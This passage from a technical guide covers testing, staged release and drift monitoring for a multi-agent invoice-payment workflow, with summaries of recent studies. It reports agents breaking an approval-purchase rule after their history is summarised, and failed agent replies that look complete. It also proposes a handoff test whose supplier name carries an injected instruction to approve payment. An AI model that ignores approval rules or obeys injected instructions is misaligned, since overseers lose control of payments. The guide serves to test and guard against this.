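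3. If the score rises to 2.89, the test stops with a fail.
4. Otherwise, the test continues.

An agent with no failures passes after 20 runs. If the true rate is 90% or 80%, the method needs about 54 runs on average, roughly half the fixed number. The preprint's worked example gives 34 for the 80% case, which doesn't follow from its formula. To use the method, B must know which rate it wants to maintain, so it still needs a reliable baseline.

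AgentAssay can also compare whole traces. It turns each trace into a short list of numbers that describe, for example, the steps taken and the amount of text produced. It then runs a statistical test for differences between the two versions across all of these numbers together. This could reveal that a new checker takes twice as many steps while still reaching the right result.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models in three scenarios (e-commerce, customer support and code generation) for a total of 227 dollars. The part of the evaluation that compared testing methods used four of the models:

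| Method | Average runs per test | Reported detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential testing | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential testing with trace comparison | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored traces | 0 | 94% |

The 78% saving is the reduction from 100 runs to 22. This is close to the best possible case because every run in the experiment succeeded, so the sequential test stopped as early as it could. The saving would be smaller for an agent that occasionally fails.

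The 86% is weaker evidence still. Every run succeeded, so there was no fall in success for the first two methods to detect, and their 0% doesn't count against them. Bhardwaj had not deliberately made any version worse, and describes experiments of that kind as in preparation. The 86% therefore measures how often the tool reported a difference in behaviour, not whether the difference did any harm. Elsewhere, the preprint gives 79% for the same result.

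The full system's zero runs can't replace a test of a new version either, because a new version has no stored traces yet, a limitation the preprint notes in its theory section. The preprint's trials were also much shorter than an invoice run. Most models used little more than 100 tokens each.

B can use the three verdicts and the sequential test now, because both use established statistics. B should treat a difference between traces as a reason to read some of them.

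### Cases where two versions choose different outcomes

Two versions can have the same success rate and still treat many invoices differently. Abbas and colleagues propose measuring the share of test cases on which they choose different outcomes:

D = number of cases with different outcomes / number of cases

For the invoice workflow, the outcomes could be "pay", "block", "send to a manager" and "ask an employee". Suppose B runs both versions on 400 invoices, and 16 outcomes change:

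| Old version | New version | Invoices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Send to a manager | 9 |
| Block | Ask an employee | 4 |
| Send to a manager | Pay | 3 |

D is 16/400, or 4%. This doesn't necessarily mean the new version is worse, because the nine extra referrals may be invoices that the old version should never have paid. Abbas and colleagues say that a value above zero is not itself a failure. B can use the statistic to identify the 16 invoices to inspect, and should start with the three that no longer reach a manager, because a mistake there costs money.

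Some of the changes may be due to chance. Suppose an agent chooses its usual outcome for each invoice 98% of the time and the same alternative the other 2%. Two runs of the same version would then differ on 3.9% of invoices, almost as many as in the example. B should therefore run the old version twice and measure how often the results differ before comparing it with the new one.

D also doesn't measure changes within an outcome. If both versions choose "pay" but the new one pays the wrong account, the invoice counts as unchanged in D, so B is still needed to check the final state. The paper includes no experiments, so it gives no guidance on what value of D is normal.

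### Testing by groups of cases

An overall success rate can rise while the workflow gets worse at one kind of invoice. A single failed case is also unreliable evidence, because the agent might succeed on the next attempt. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests groups of related cases.

Muse and colleagues used 500 code-repair tasks. CASPER groups tasks on which the agent behaved similarly, for example by spending a similar share of the run on testing. Within each group, the old version either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. The researchers then compared each group's failures before and after four changes.

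| Change | Overall success before | Overall success after | Groups with more failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model from a different family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting finished work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls instead of commands written as text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The last change raised the success rate by almost 25 points, yet a fifth of the groups had more failures than before. The success rate fell by almost 6 points in the third row, where the rewording mainly concerned how the agent hands in its work.

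These counts probably exaggerate the harm. The groups averaged about ten tasks, and one extra failure was enough to count a group as worse. CASPER also formed the groups from the old version's results. A group in which the old version happened to succeed on every task can only stay the same or get worse.

CASPER also saves effort by running a few tasks from each group on the new version and ranking the groups by how likely performance on them is to have dropped. Muse and colleagues tested it only on code repair and compared it only with a random order, which it outperformed.

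For a design that several organisations share, each organisation is an obvious group. Suppose the design team tests a new version on 300 of A's invoices and 100 of B's:

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 270 of 300 (90%) | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| B | 90 of 100 (90%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Total | 360 of 400 (90%) | 367 of 400 (92%) |

A team that looked only at the total would release this version everywhere. B's 8-point fall might be due to chance, because 100 runs are too few to detect a fall of that size reliably, but it is large enough to justify more runs before B accepts the update. B could also divide its cases into groups such as rent, foreign currency and credit notes.

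Testing more groups makes false alarms more likely. With a 5% risk in each of 20 independent groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. AgentAssay uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each group as the number of groups grows. This also makes real falls harder to detect, so B should choose a few groups in advance instead of testing every possible division afterwards.

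### Replaying a recorded failure with new code

Some questions can be answered without hundreds of runs. For example, if A adds a currency check to its payment tool, it mainly wants to know whether the check would have stopped a bad payment on record. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe a program for such tests. They released the program in September.

Chronicle records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. It can later supply some of these outputs from the record and run the other steps with new code. For a payment in the wrong currency, the test would go like this:

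1. Chronicle supplies the model's recorded request, including the wrong currency.
2. The new payment tool processes that request in a sandbox.
3. The steps after the payment tool also run, so the test includes the consequences of a refusal.
4. The test passes if the tool refused the payment.

An ordinary test that replays recorded answers often replaces the payment tool with a recording too, so the test returns the old, bad payment even if someone has added a currency check.

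Chawla and Koul of Microsoft tried Chronicle on six incidents. These included the wrong currency, a substituted payout account, and a trade in which the software treated a dollar amount as a number of shares. In all six, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. It also passed after harmless edits.

They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant. The tests caught 51 of these, while tests that replaced every step caught none. Of the 141 missed changes, 110 had no effect on the recorded input, and 31 affected only details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the missed changes let the recorded bad action through.

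The 110 show why a single recording is not enough. If someone at A accidentally raised the approval limit from 10,000 to 12,000 euros, a test based on the 14,200-euro payment for the desks would still pass, because that payment is above both limits. A also needs a test with a payment just above 10,000 euros.

Chronicle's evidence is narrow. The model responses in the six incidents were simulated, so the perfect repeatability of the replays is weak evidence of how a live model would behave. Each incident had only three steps, with no retries and no handoffs between agents. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, which makes success on all six incidents less surprising.

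Replay suits changes to tools and policy checks. It can't show whether a new model would still propose the bad payment, because replay takes the proposal from the record. To test a new model or new instructions, A has to run the model many times.

### Testing the handoffs

Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail when they work together. Badagi and colleagues point out that agents communicate in ordinary language, so their messages can be ambiguous or lose context. For example, the reading agent may report "1.250" from a German invoice, meaning 1,250 euros, and the checking agent may take it for one euro and 25 cents.

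B can test the handoff to the checker without running the reader. It gives the checker results with deliberate faults, such as:

- an amount without a currency
- a missing invoice number
- the same result twice
- a supplier name that contains an instruction to approve the payment

The checker should reject each of these or ask about it. Ordinary software can catch the first two by rejecting any handoff with an empty field.

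Handoffs also raise the workflow's failure rate. With them, the invoice workflow has five steps: reading, the handoff to the checker, checking, the handoff to the payer, and payment. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, the workflow succeeds 90.4% of the time (0.98⁵), compared with 94% for the three agents alone. At 96% per step, it succeeds 81.5% of the time.

This is a good reason to test the whole workflow as well as each agent. By the formula above, B would need about 1,240 runs of each version to detect a fall from 98% to 96% in a single step. If all five steps became worse together, B could detect it with about 260 runs of the whole workflow. Those runs wouldn't show which step was responsible, so B would then go through the traces.

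Failures are often correlated. A blurred scan, for example, may confuse both the reader and the checker. When failures fall on the same invoices, fewer invoices fail overall. If each of five steps succeeds on 98% of invoices, the workflow's success rate could range from 90%, if no invoice fails more than one step, to 98%, if the same invoices fail every step.

The true rate can also be lower than 90% if B tested each step on clean inputs, because in live work the checker also receives the reader's errors. It can be higher if a later step repairs an earlier mistake. B should therefore use the multiplied rate for planning and measure the whole workflow before release. Bhardwaj leaves a statistical theory of testing several agents together as an open problem.

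### A staged release across organisations

In their checklist, Huo and colleagues ask for four things before release: acceptance criteria, a full test in an environment much like the live one, human oversight and a way to return to the old version. The following stages build on that list. The percentages are starting points that B should adjust to its own risks.

| Stage | What the new version does at B | Stop if |
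| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded cases | Processes the test set with payments switched off | It breaks a payment rule, or does worse than the old version |
| Running alongside | Processes live invoices, while a program records its payment requests without carrying them out | It proposes an account that isn't on record, or employees judge its different choices to be worse |
| Small share | Handles 5% of invoices, with a person approving every payment | The approver finds a wrong supplier, amount or account |
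| Expansion | Handles 25%, then 50%, then all invoices under B's normal approval rules | A wrong payment goes out, or the share sent to managers rises well above the usual 19% |

If the result at any stage is inconclusive, B should stay at that stage longer. B should write down the stopping rules before the stage begins, because people who have waited weeks for an update will find reasons to excuse a bad result. If B wants to check the success rate every day, it should use a sequential test, because repeating an ordinary test daily raises the risk of a false alarm well above 5%.

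At 300 invoices a day, the new version would process 214 invoices alongside the old one in less than a day. But rent invoices arrive once a month, so B should continue this stage through at least one month-end. If the new version handles 5% of invoices, or 15 a day, it takes about 14 working days to process 214.

Running the new version alongside the old one has two weaknesses. The new version never receives the accounting system's real response to a payment, so B can't observe how the new version handles an error. The old version's choice may also be wrong, so an employee has to judge the cases where the two disagree. The new version needs its own memory during this stage, or its notes could affect the old version's live work.

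The design team should begin with one organisation, preferably one that can easily reverse a mistaken payment, and wait until the update is in full use there before starting elsewhere. If A goes first, its results can reveal faults in the shared software, but B still goes through the stages itself because A's results can't show that the update works with B's rules and invoices.

B's head of accounts payable should also be able to veto a new version and keep the old one for the delay period in the contract, even if every other organisation has accepted the change and the pooled results look good. Urgent security repairs remain the exception. The drawback is that the supplier has to maintain two versions in the meantime.

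Before the small-share stage, B should practise switching back to the old version and measure how long it takes. Switching back doesn't reverse payments already sent, and it is impossible once the provider has retired the old model.

Small changes can skip some stages. If B raises its own limit from 2,500 to 5,000 euros, it can replay recorded payment requests through the policy check and test a few invoices above and below the new limit. A new model should go through all four stages. After that, B relies on monitoring the live work.

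## Detecting changes in behaviour after release

Suppose B released the new version in March, when the agents handled 90% of scored invoices correctly. In June they handle 84% correctly, and nobody at B knows of any change. B has to find the cause, because each possible cause needs a different fix.

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) lists model updates, prompt edits and changes in the incoming data as reasons why a live system's outputs shift. Two other causes matter for the invoice workflow, because agents that keep a memory can get worse as the memory grows, and an organisation can change a rule without updating its agents.

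### Four causes and their signals

| Cause | Example at B | Live results | Fixed test cases | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed component | The provider updates the model | Worse | Worse | Version numbers in the run records |
| Changed incoming work | A new supplier sends invoices with 60 lines | Worse | Unchanged | Mix of suppliers, languages and invoice lengths |
| Accumulated memory or context | The checker relies on an outdated note about a supplier | Worse | Unchanged with an empty memory, worse with a copy of the live one | Saved notes and unusually long runs |
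| Changed rule that the agents haven't followed | The finance policy lowers the approval limit to 2,000 euros, but the configuration still has 2,500 | Apparently unchanged | Unchanged | Dates of the written rule and the setting |

Fixed test cases help B tell whether a component or the incoming work has changed. Every day, B runs the same 40 stored invoices with payments switched off. A new supplier can't affect these results, so if they get worse along with the live work, B should suspect a component. If only the live work gets worse, B should look at the new invoices and then at the memory.

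Forty test runs a day at 20 cents each cost 8 dollars. One day's results are too noisy to act on, but a week gives 280 runs. The tests must use the same software version and settings as the live work, and they must not write to the live memory.

A changed rule is harder to detect because the agents behave as before, so strictly speaking this isn't behavioural drift. Test scores also stay high because the test cases still contain the old limit. As with a limit inherited from A, B has to compare the setting with the written policy whenever either changes, and perhaps every three months in any case.

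B can also monitor signals that need no scoring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking each agent's error rate, the number of messages between agents, the cost per task and the share of tasks referred to a person. A sudden rise in one agent's errors suggests a faulty change or different inputs. More messages may mean two agents are stuck in a loop. The guide treats a rising share of referred tasks as an early warning of declining capability, but B's share could also rise from 19% to 26% because higher supplier prices have pushed more invoices over the limit.

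### The Claude Code postmortem

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem dated 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings.

| Start | Change | Effect | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March | A lower default for reasoning effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits, but users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
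| 26 March | A fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in the final answer | A 3% drop on one evaluation | 20 April |

The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build agents. They did not affect the API, through which programs call the models directly, so a company that used the same models in its own harness would have had no problem.

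Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems users had reported. Each change affected different users at different times, so the reports looked much like the usual variation in feedback. The fault of 26 March had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

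Organisation B should take the idle-session fault seriously because its runs often pause. An invoice for 6,200 euros may wait hours for a manager's approval. A test case that runs without pausing would never trigger such a fault, so B should include one that waits two hours for approval. It should also test the exact version that handles live invoices. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code for the same reason.

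The change of 4 March was deliberate. Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and it explained the new default to users. That trade-off might suit a programmer waiting for a reply but not a payment workflow that runs overnight. B should set such options explicitly, because a supplier can change a default for everyone.

In this case, one supplier's change can reach every organisation that shares the harness, while each has too little evidence to recognise it. If the 3% drop was from 90% to 87%, B would need about 1,900 runs of each version to detect it reliably. If their run records include the versions, several organisations can compare their results before and after the same change.

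Anthropic has promised to gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality, and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it edits the harness's instructions. The postmortem is the company's own account, and it doesn't estimate how much worse customers' work became overall.

### Detecting a changed model from outside

B's records contain the name of the model it requested, but the provider may have changed the model behind that name. Researchers have developed inexpensive ways for customers to check.

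Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones along with the answer. The check works like this:

1. Every hour, a program sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output with these log probabilities.
2. It averages each token's value over 24 requests, because the values fluctuate even when the model stays the same.
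3. It compares the averages from two adjacent periods of 24 requests. The test score is the average absolute difference.
4. It raises an alarm if the score is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users might expect these models to be more stable.

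Companies that host open-weight models accounted for most of the suspected changes, which is unsurprising because they ran most of the endpoints. But their endpoints also had a higher rate of suspected changes, about 1.1 per year of observation compared with 0.3 for the others, by a rough calculation from each provider's totals. The 0.3 figure is uncertain because it is based on only three changes.

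The researchers had no independent record of what changed. They asked four providers, and none gave details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

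Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero. Most prompts then always produce the same first token. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the calculation decide between them. Even a small change to the model can break the tie.

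The program finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. It samples each of five border inputs 50 times for a baseline, then three times at each later check. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, an unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer all three times. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so using several prompts makes a false alarm much less likely.

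The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight persistent changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. In a later search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs for up to 78% of them. The method can't work where the provider hides the model's reasoning, because that also hides the first output token.

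Both methods are designed to detect very small changes, so an alarm doesn't mean that the agents' work has become worse. The provider may have improved the model or moved it to faster computers. After an alarm, B should run its fixed test cases and compare the results with the baseline.

A probe that finds no change doesn't prove that the agent is working properly either. Neither method would have detected the Claude Code problems, because the API was unaffected. A fault may also affect only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. If B had sent 15 test requests a day, only two or three would have been affected at that peak.

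### The Agent Stability Index

Monitoring products often combine many measures into one score. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes such a score for multi-agent systems, called the Agent Stability Index. It averages three measures within each of four categories, then weights and combines the four averages. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Category | Weight | Measures | Index if this category alone falls to zero |
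| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, similarity of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy | 0.70 |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice, order and arguments of tool calls | 0.75 |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement, messages per handoff, keeping to roles | 0.75 |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of output, new kinds of error, human intervention | 0.80 |

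The alarm sounds when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Rath calls human intervention the "ultimate drift indicator", but its weight in the index is 0.20/3, or about 0.067. If every run needed human correction and nothing else changed, a perfect score would fall from 1 to about 0.933, still far above the alarm level.

Response consistency is the only category whose total collapse would trigger the alarm on its own. None of the 12 measures is simply the share of tasks the agents completed correctly. The index can also fall when agents improve, because better tool choices count as a change from the baseline.

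Rath simulated 847 workflows and reports that drift, defined as an index below 0.85, appeared after a median of 73 interactions. The success rate was 50.6% in workflows that drifted and 87.3% in stable ones. All the paper's results come from simulation, and the observation windows of up to 18 months mentioned in its limitations section were also simulated. At 300 invoices a day, B would pass 73 interactions on the first morning, so it shouldn't use that number to schedule reviews or restarts.

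Several of the individual measures are still useful. B could track human intervention, tool choice and handoff length separately, with a limit for each, so that a collapse in one isn't averaged out by the others.

### Measured changes in long-running agents

Controlled experiments give better evidence than the simulation did that agents can get worse without any change to the model. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) studied what happens when a harness shortens a long history. Each test gave an agent a rule, filled the history with other work, and ended with a request for something the rule prohibited. The seven models never broke the rule while the full history was available, but they broke it in 30% of cases after the harness had replaced the older part with a summary.

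The rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. For a rule that required approval for purchases above $100, violations rose by 43 percentage points. The cause was usually the summary, which kept the task and dropped the rule. In one comparison, Chen varied where the rule appeared:

| Location of the rule | Rise in violations after summarising |
| --- | --- |
| System message, which the harness preserves | 0 points |
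| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool result | 33 points |

Chen used deliberately short summaries, so other harnesses may lose fewer rules. Raising the allowed length from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. Repeating the rule after each summary prevented all violations in the main tests and took about 47 tokens. B's approval limit is safer still, because the policy check enforces it outside the model. An instruction such as "contact the buyer before the supplier" may exist only in the prompt, so B should put it in the system message and test it in a long agent run.

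Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, examined agents' memory over 50 sessions. They planted facts in generated conversations, changed some of them later, and asked about them at intervals. At session 30, they also replaced the model that maintained the memory, and they compared the result with a run that kept the original model. The table gives results for GPT-6 Luna, one of the newer models they tested, with four of the ten memory systems.

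| Memory system | Facts lost from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value | Extra facts lost after the model swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches the original conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| Model keeps its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Repeatedly consolidated memory | 97% | 17 points | 4% | None |

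No system was best at everything. The system that kept all the original conversations lost no information, but it often retrieved an old value. The consolidated memory kept the latest values well but lost almost all the facts that never changed.

For B, an old value could be a supplier's previous bank account, so the agents should look up bank accounts and approval limits in B's databases for every invoice instead of using remembered values. B can't rely on complaints alone to find this kind of failure. When Zhu and colleagues asked agents to complete tasks that depended on a remembered fact, most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the agents asked the user for help in only a minority of them.

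These experiments show that agents can lose rules and facts, but not how often this happens in companies. The conversations and requests were artificial, and Zhu and colleagues measured answers rather than payments.

Longer tasks can also cause failures that look like drift. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine models follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each step. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in every run with four steps, 67% of runs with eight and 27% with sixteen. The models are old by now and the tasks are synthetic, but the same effect could mislead B. If a new supplier's invoices need twice as many steps, more runs will fail even though the agents are no worse than before. B should compare runs of similar length before concluding that the agents have changed.

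### Pooled and local monitoring

Suppose 40 organisations use the invoice workflow, and each scores 30 runs a week against a baseline of 90%. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in a measured rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.9, it is 5.5 percentage points for one organisation's 30 runs and 0.87 points for all 1,200 runs together.

| Change | At one affected organisation | In the pool |
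| --- | --- | --- |
| Every organisation falls to 85% | 0.9 standard errors | 5.8 standard errors |
| One organisation falls to 70% | 3.7 standard errors | 0.6 standard errors |

The shared fall of 5 points is unmistakable in the pooled results, but no single organisation could recognise it, because a week that bad is common by chance. A fall of 20 points at one organisation shows up in its own results but lowers the pooled rate by only half a point, so a supplier that looked only at the total would miss it. The organisations therefore need both the pooled rate and the rate for each organisation.

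*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) says that separate monitoring systems can each report normal behaviour while the agents together show a problem. The organisations could avoid this without sharing invoices if each sent the supplier its weekly numbers of scored and successful runs, with the versions it used.

Comparing results by version matters because an update may have reached only some organisations. Suppose ten of the 40 organisations have a new harness, and their success rate falls from 90% to 85%. The pooled rate for all 40 falls by 1.25 points, or 1.4 standard errors, which is easy to dismiss. For the ten alone, the fall is 2.9 standard errors.

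These calculations assume that all organisations have the same, exactly known baseline and that runs are independent. If A's usual rate is 95% and B's is 85%, the pooled rate rises when A contributes a larger share of the scored runs, even if nothing has improved. To avoid this, the supplier should compare each organisation's successes with the number expected from its own baseline, then add up the differences. Runs also aren't independent if ten of B's 30 invoices come from one vendor whose layout causes reading errors. B's results then provide less evidence than 30 independent runs would.

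Measuring a drop in standard errors can also make a result from a small sample seem rarer than it is. An unchanged organisation would have 21 or fewer successes in 30 runs about once in 500 weeks, but the normal distribution gives a figure of once in several thousand. With 40 organisations, an alarm set at 21 or fewer successes would produce a false alarm about every 12 weeks.

### Control charts, cumulative sums and false alarms

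A control chart plots a measure over time and marks the limits of its normal variation. If B scores 100 runs a week and normally finds 10 failures, the standard deviation is 3 failures. A common choice is to investigate any result more than three standard deviations from normal, so B would set the upper limit at 19.

This works well for sudden failures but slowly for gradual ones. A cumulative sum adds up small deviations from week to week. B could subtract 12 from each week's number of failures, add the result to the previous total, and replace any negative total with zero. Subtracting 12 instead of 10 keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Here B investigates when the total exceeds 10:

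| Week | Failures in 100 runs | Above the chart's limit of 19? | Cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | No | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | No | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | No | 9 |
| 6 | 16 | No | 13: investigate |

The control chart raises no alarm in these six weeks. B can use both methods, and should test its limits on past data to see how often they would have caused false alarms.

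The number of false alarms depends on the number of tests as well as the limits. If the supplier tests five measures a week at each of 40 organisations, it runs 200 weekly tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about ten will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed, and staff may soon ignore the alarms. Log-probability tracking has the same problem on a larger scale. Hourly tests at 189 endpoints add up to more than 4,500 a day, which explains why the researchers required a deviation as large as 12 standard deviations.

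The supplier could require two bad weeks in a row before it investigates. If the weeks are independent, this reduces expected false alarms from ten a week to 0.5, but it delays the response to a real problem. AWS recommends alerts for persistent negative trends instead of single dips, alongside alerts for crossing a threshold. It also recommends labelling every deployment and configuration change on the timeline, so staff can match a decline with a possible cause.

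A waiting period makes sense for small changes in the success rate, but B should investigate the same day if the payer proposes even one payment to an account that isn't on record.

### When the scorer changes

If B uses a language model to score the agents' work, that model can change too. The scorer in the earlier example judged 95% of good runs and 95% of bad runs correctly, which gave a measured success rate of 86% when the true rate was 90%. Suppose the provider updates the scorer so that it passes 98% of good runs and 40% of bad ones, and in the same month the agents' true success rate falls to 80%. The measured rate would still be about 86%.

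The reported rate is now 0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 40%, or 86.4%. It has barely changed, even though the number of bad runs has doubled. Conversely, a stricter scorer can make unchanged agents look worse.

B can detect a change in the scorer by storing runs that employees have already judged, say 100 good and 100 bad, and having the scorer judge them again every week. In the example, the number of bad runs that the scorer passes would jump from about 5 to 40. The agents play no part in this test, so they can't have caused the jump.

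Stored runs don't include new kinds of mistakes, so people also need to score recent work. Each month, an employee at B could check 50 runs that the scorer had passed, without knowing the scorer's verdict. The employee would probably find no bad runs among them before the update and about five after it. The sample should also include some runs that the scorer failed, in case it has become too strict. People can become stricter or more lenient too, so two employees should sometimes score the same runs.

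People are still needed when several models do the scoring. Chen had three models judge whether a summary still contained a rule. Pairs of models agreed in only 62–83% of cases, and one model gave the same answer every time.

### Responding to drift

When B has good reason to think that the agents' behaviour has changed, it should take these steps in order:

1. Limit the agents' authority. B can send the affected payments to a manager without knowing the cause, and should stop payments altogether if money has gone to a wrong account.
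2. Preserve the records. B suspends deletion and copies the traces, configuration and memory before anyone tries a repair.
3. Compare versions. B lists what changed between the last good week and the first bad one, including the scorer, and runs the fixed cases on both versions.
4. Restore the last accepted version if a changed component is the likely cause.
5. Notify the supplier and the other organisations that use the same component.
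6. Set a new baseline only after a review.

Managers would need about 15 hours a day to approve all 300 daily invoices at three minutes each. If the mistakes affect only foreign-currency invoices, B can limit the extra approvals to those.

If the incoming invoices have changed, restoring the old version won't help, and B should have employees process the difficult invoices until the design team has adapted the agents and added test cases. If a rule has changed, B needs to correct the setting and the expected test results. If the old version has a known security flaw or the provider has retired its model, B should keep the extra approvals until a replacement passes its tests.

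*Agent System Operations* (2026) describes a recovery process that returns a system to a healthy checkpoint and repeats the affected steps. Repeating a payment is risky because the first attempt may have succeeded. B should look up each payment in the accounting system before it repeats anything.

Restarting an agent may also leave part of the problem in place. In a small experiment in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), a hard reset reduced measured drift by only a third over nine trials. In a separate test, contamination rose from 40% to 75% along a chain of four agents. If the checker has saved a false note about a supplier, B should also search for it in the payer's waiting jobs and any shared files.

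The notice to other organisations should go out as soon as B suspects that a shared component is at fault, because they may be paying wrong invoices too. It should give the component's version, the date the problem began, and a test case that reproduces the problem without confidential data. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples posted by users helped it find the Claude Code faults.

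B should keep the old baseline during the investigation. Some monitoring software recalculates the baseline automatically from recent weeks, which can hide a slow decline. If the success rate falls by one point a week, it is never more than 2.5 points below the average of the previous four weeks, even after falling 20 points in total. B's head of accounts payable should approve a new baseline only after employees have checked a sample of recent runs and accepted the new behaviour. The record should include the old baseline, the new one and the reason for the change.
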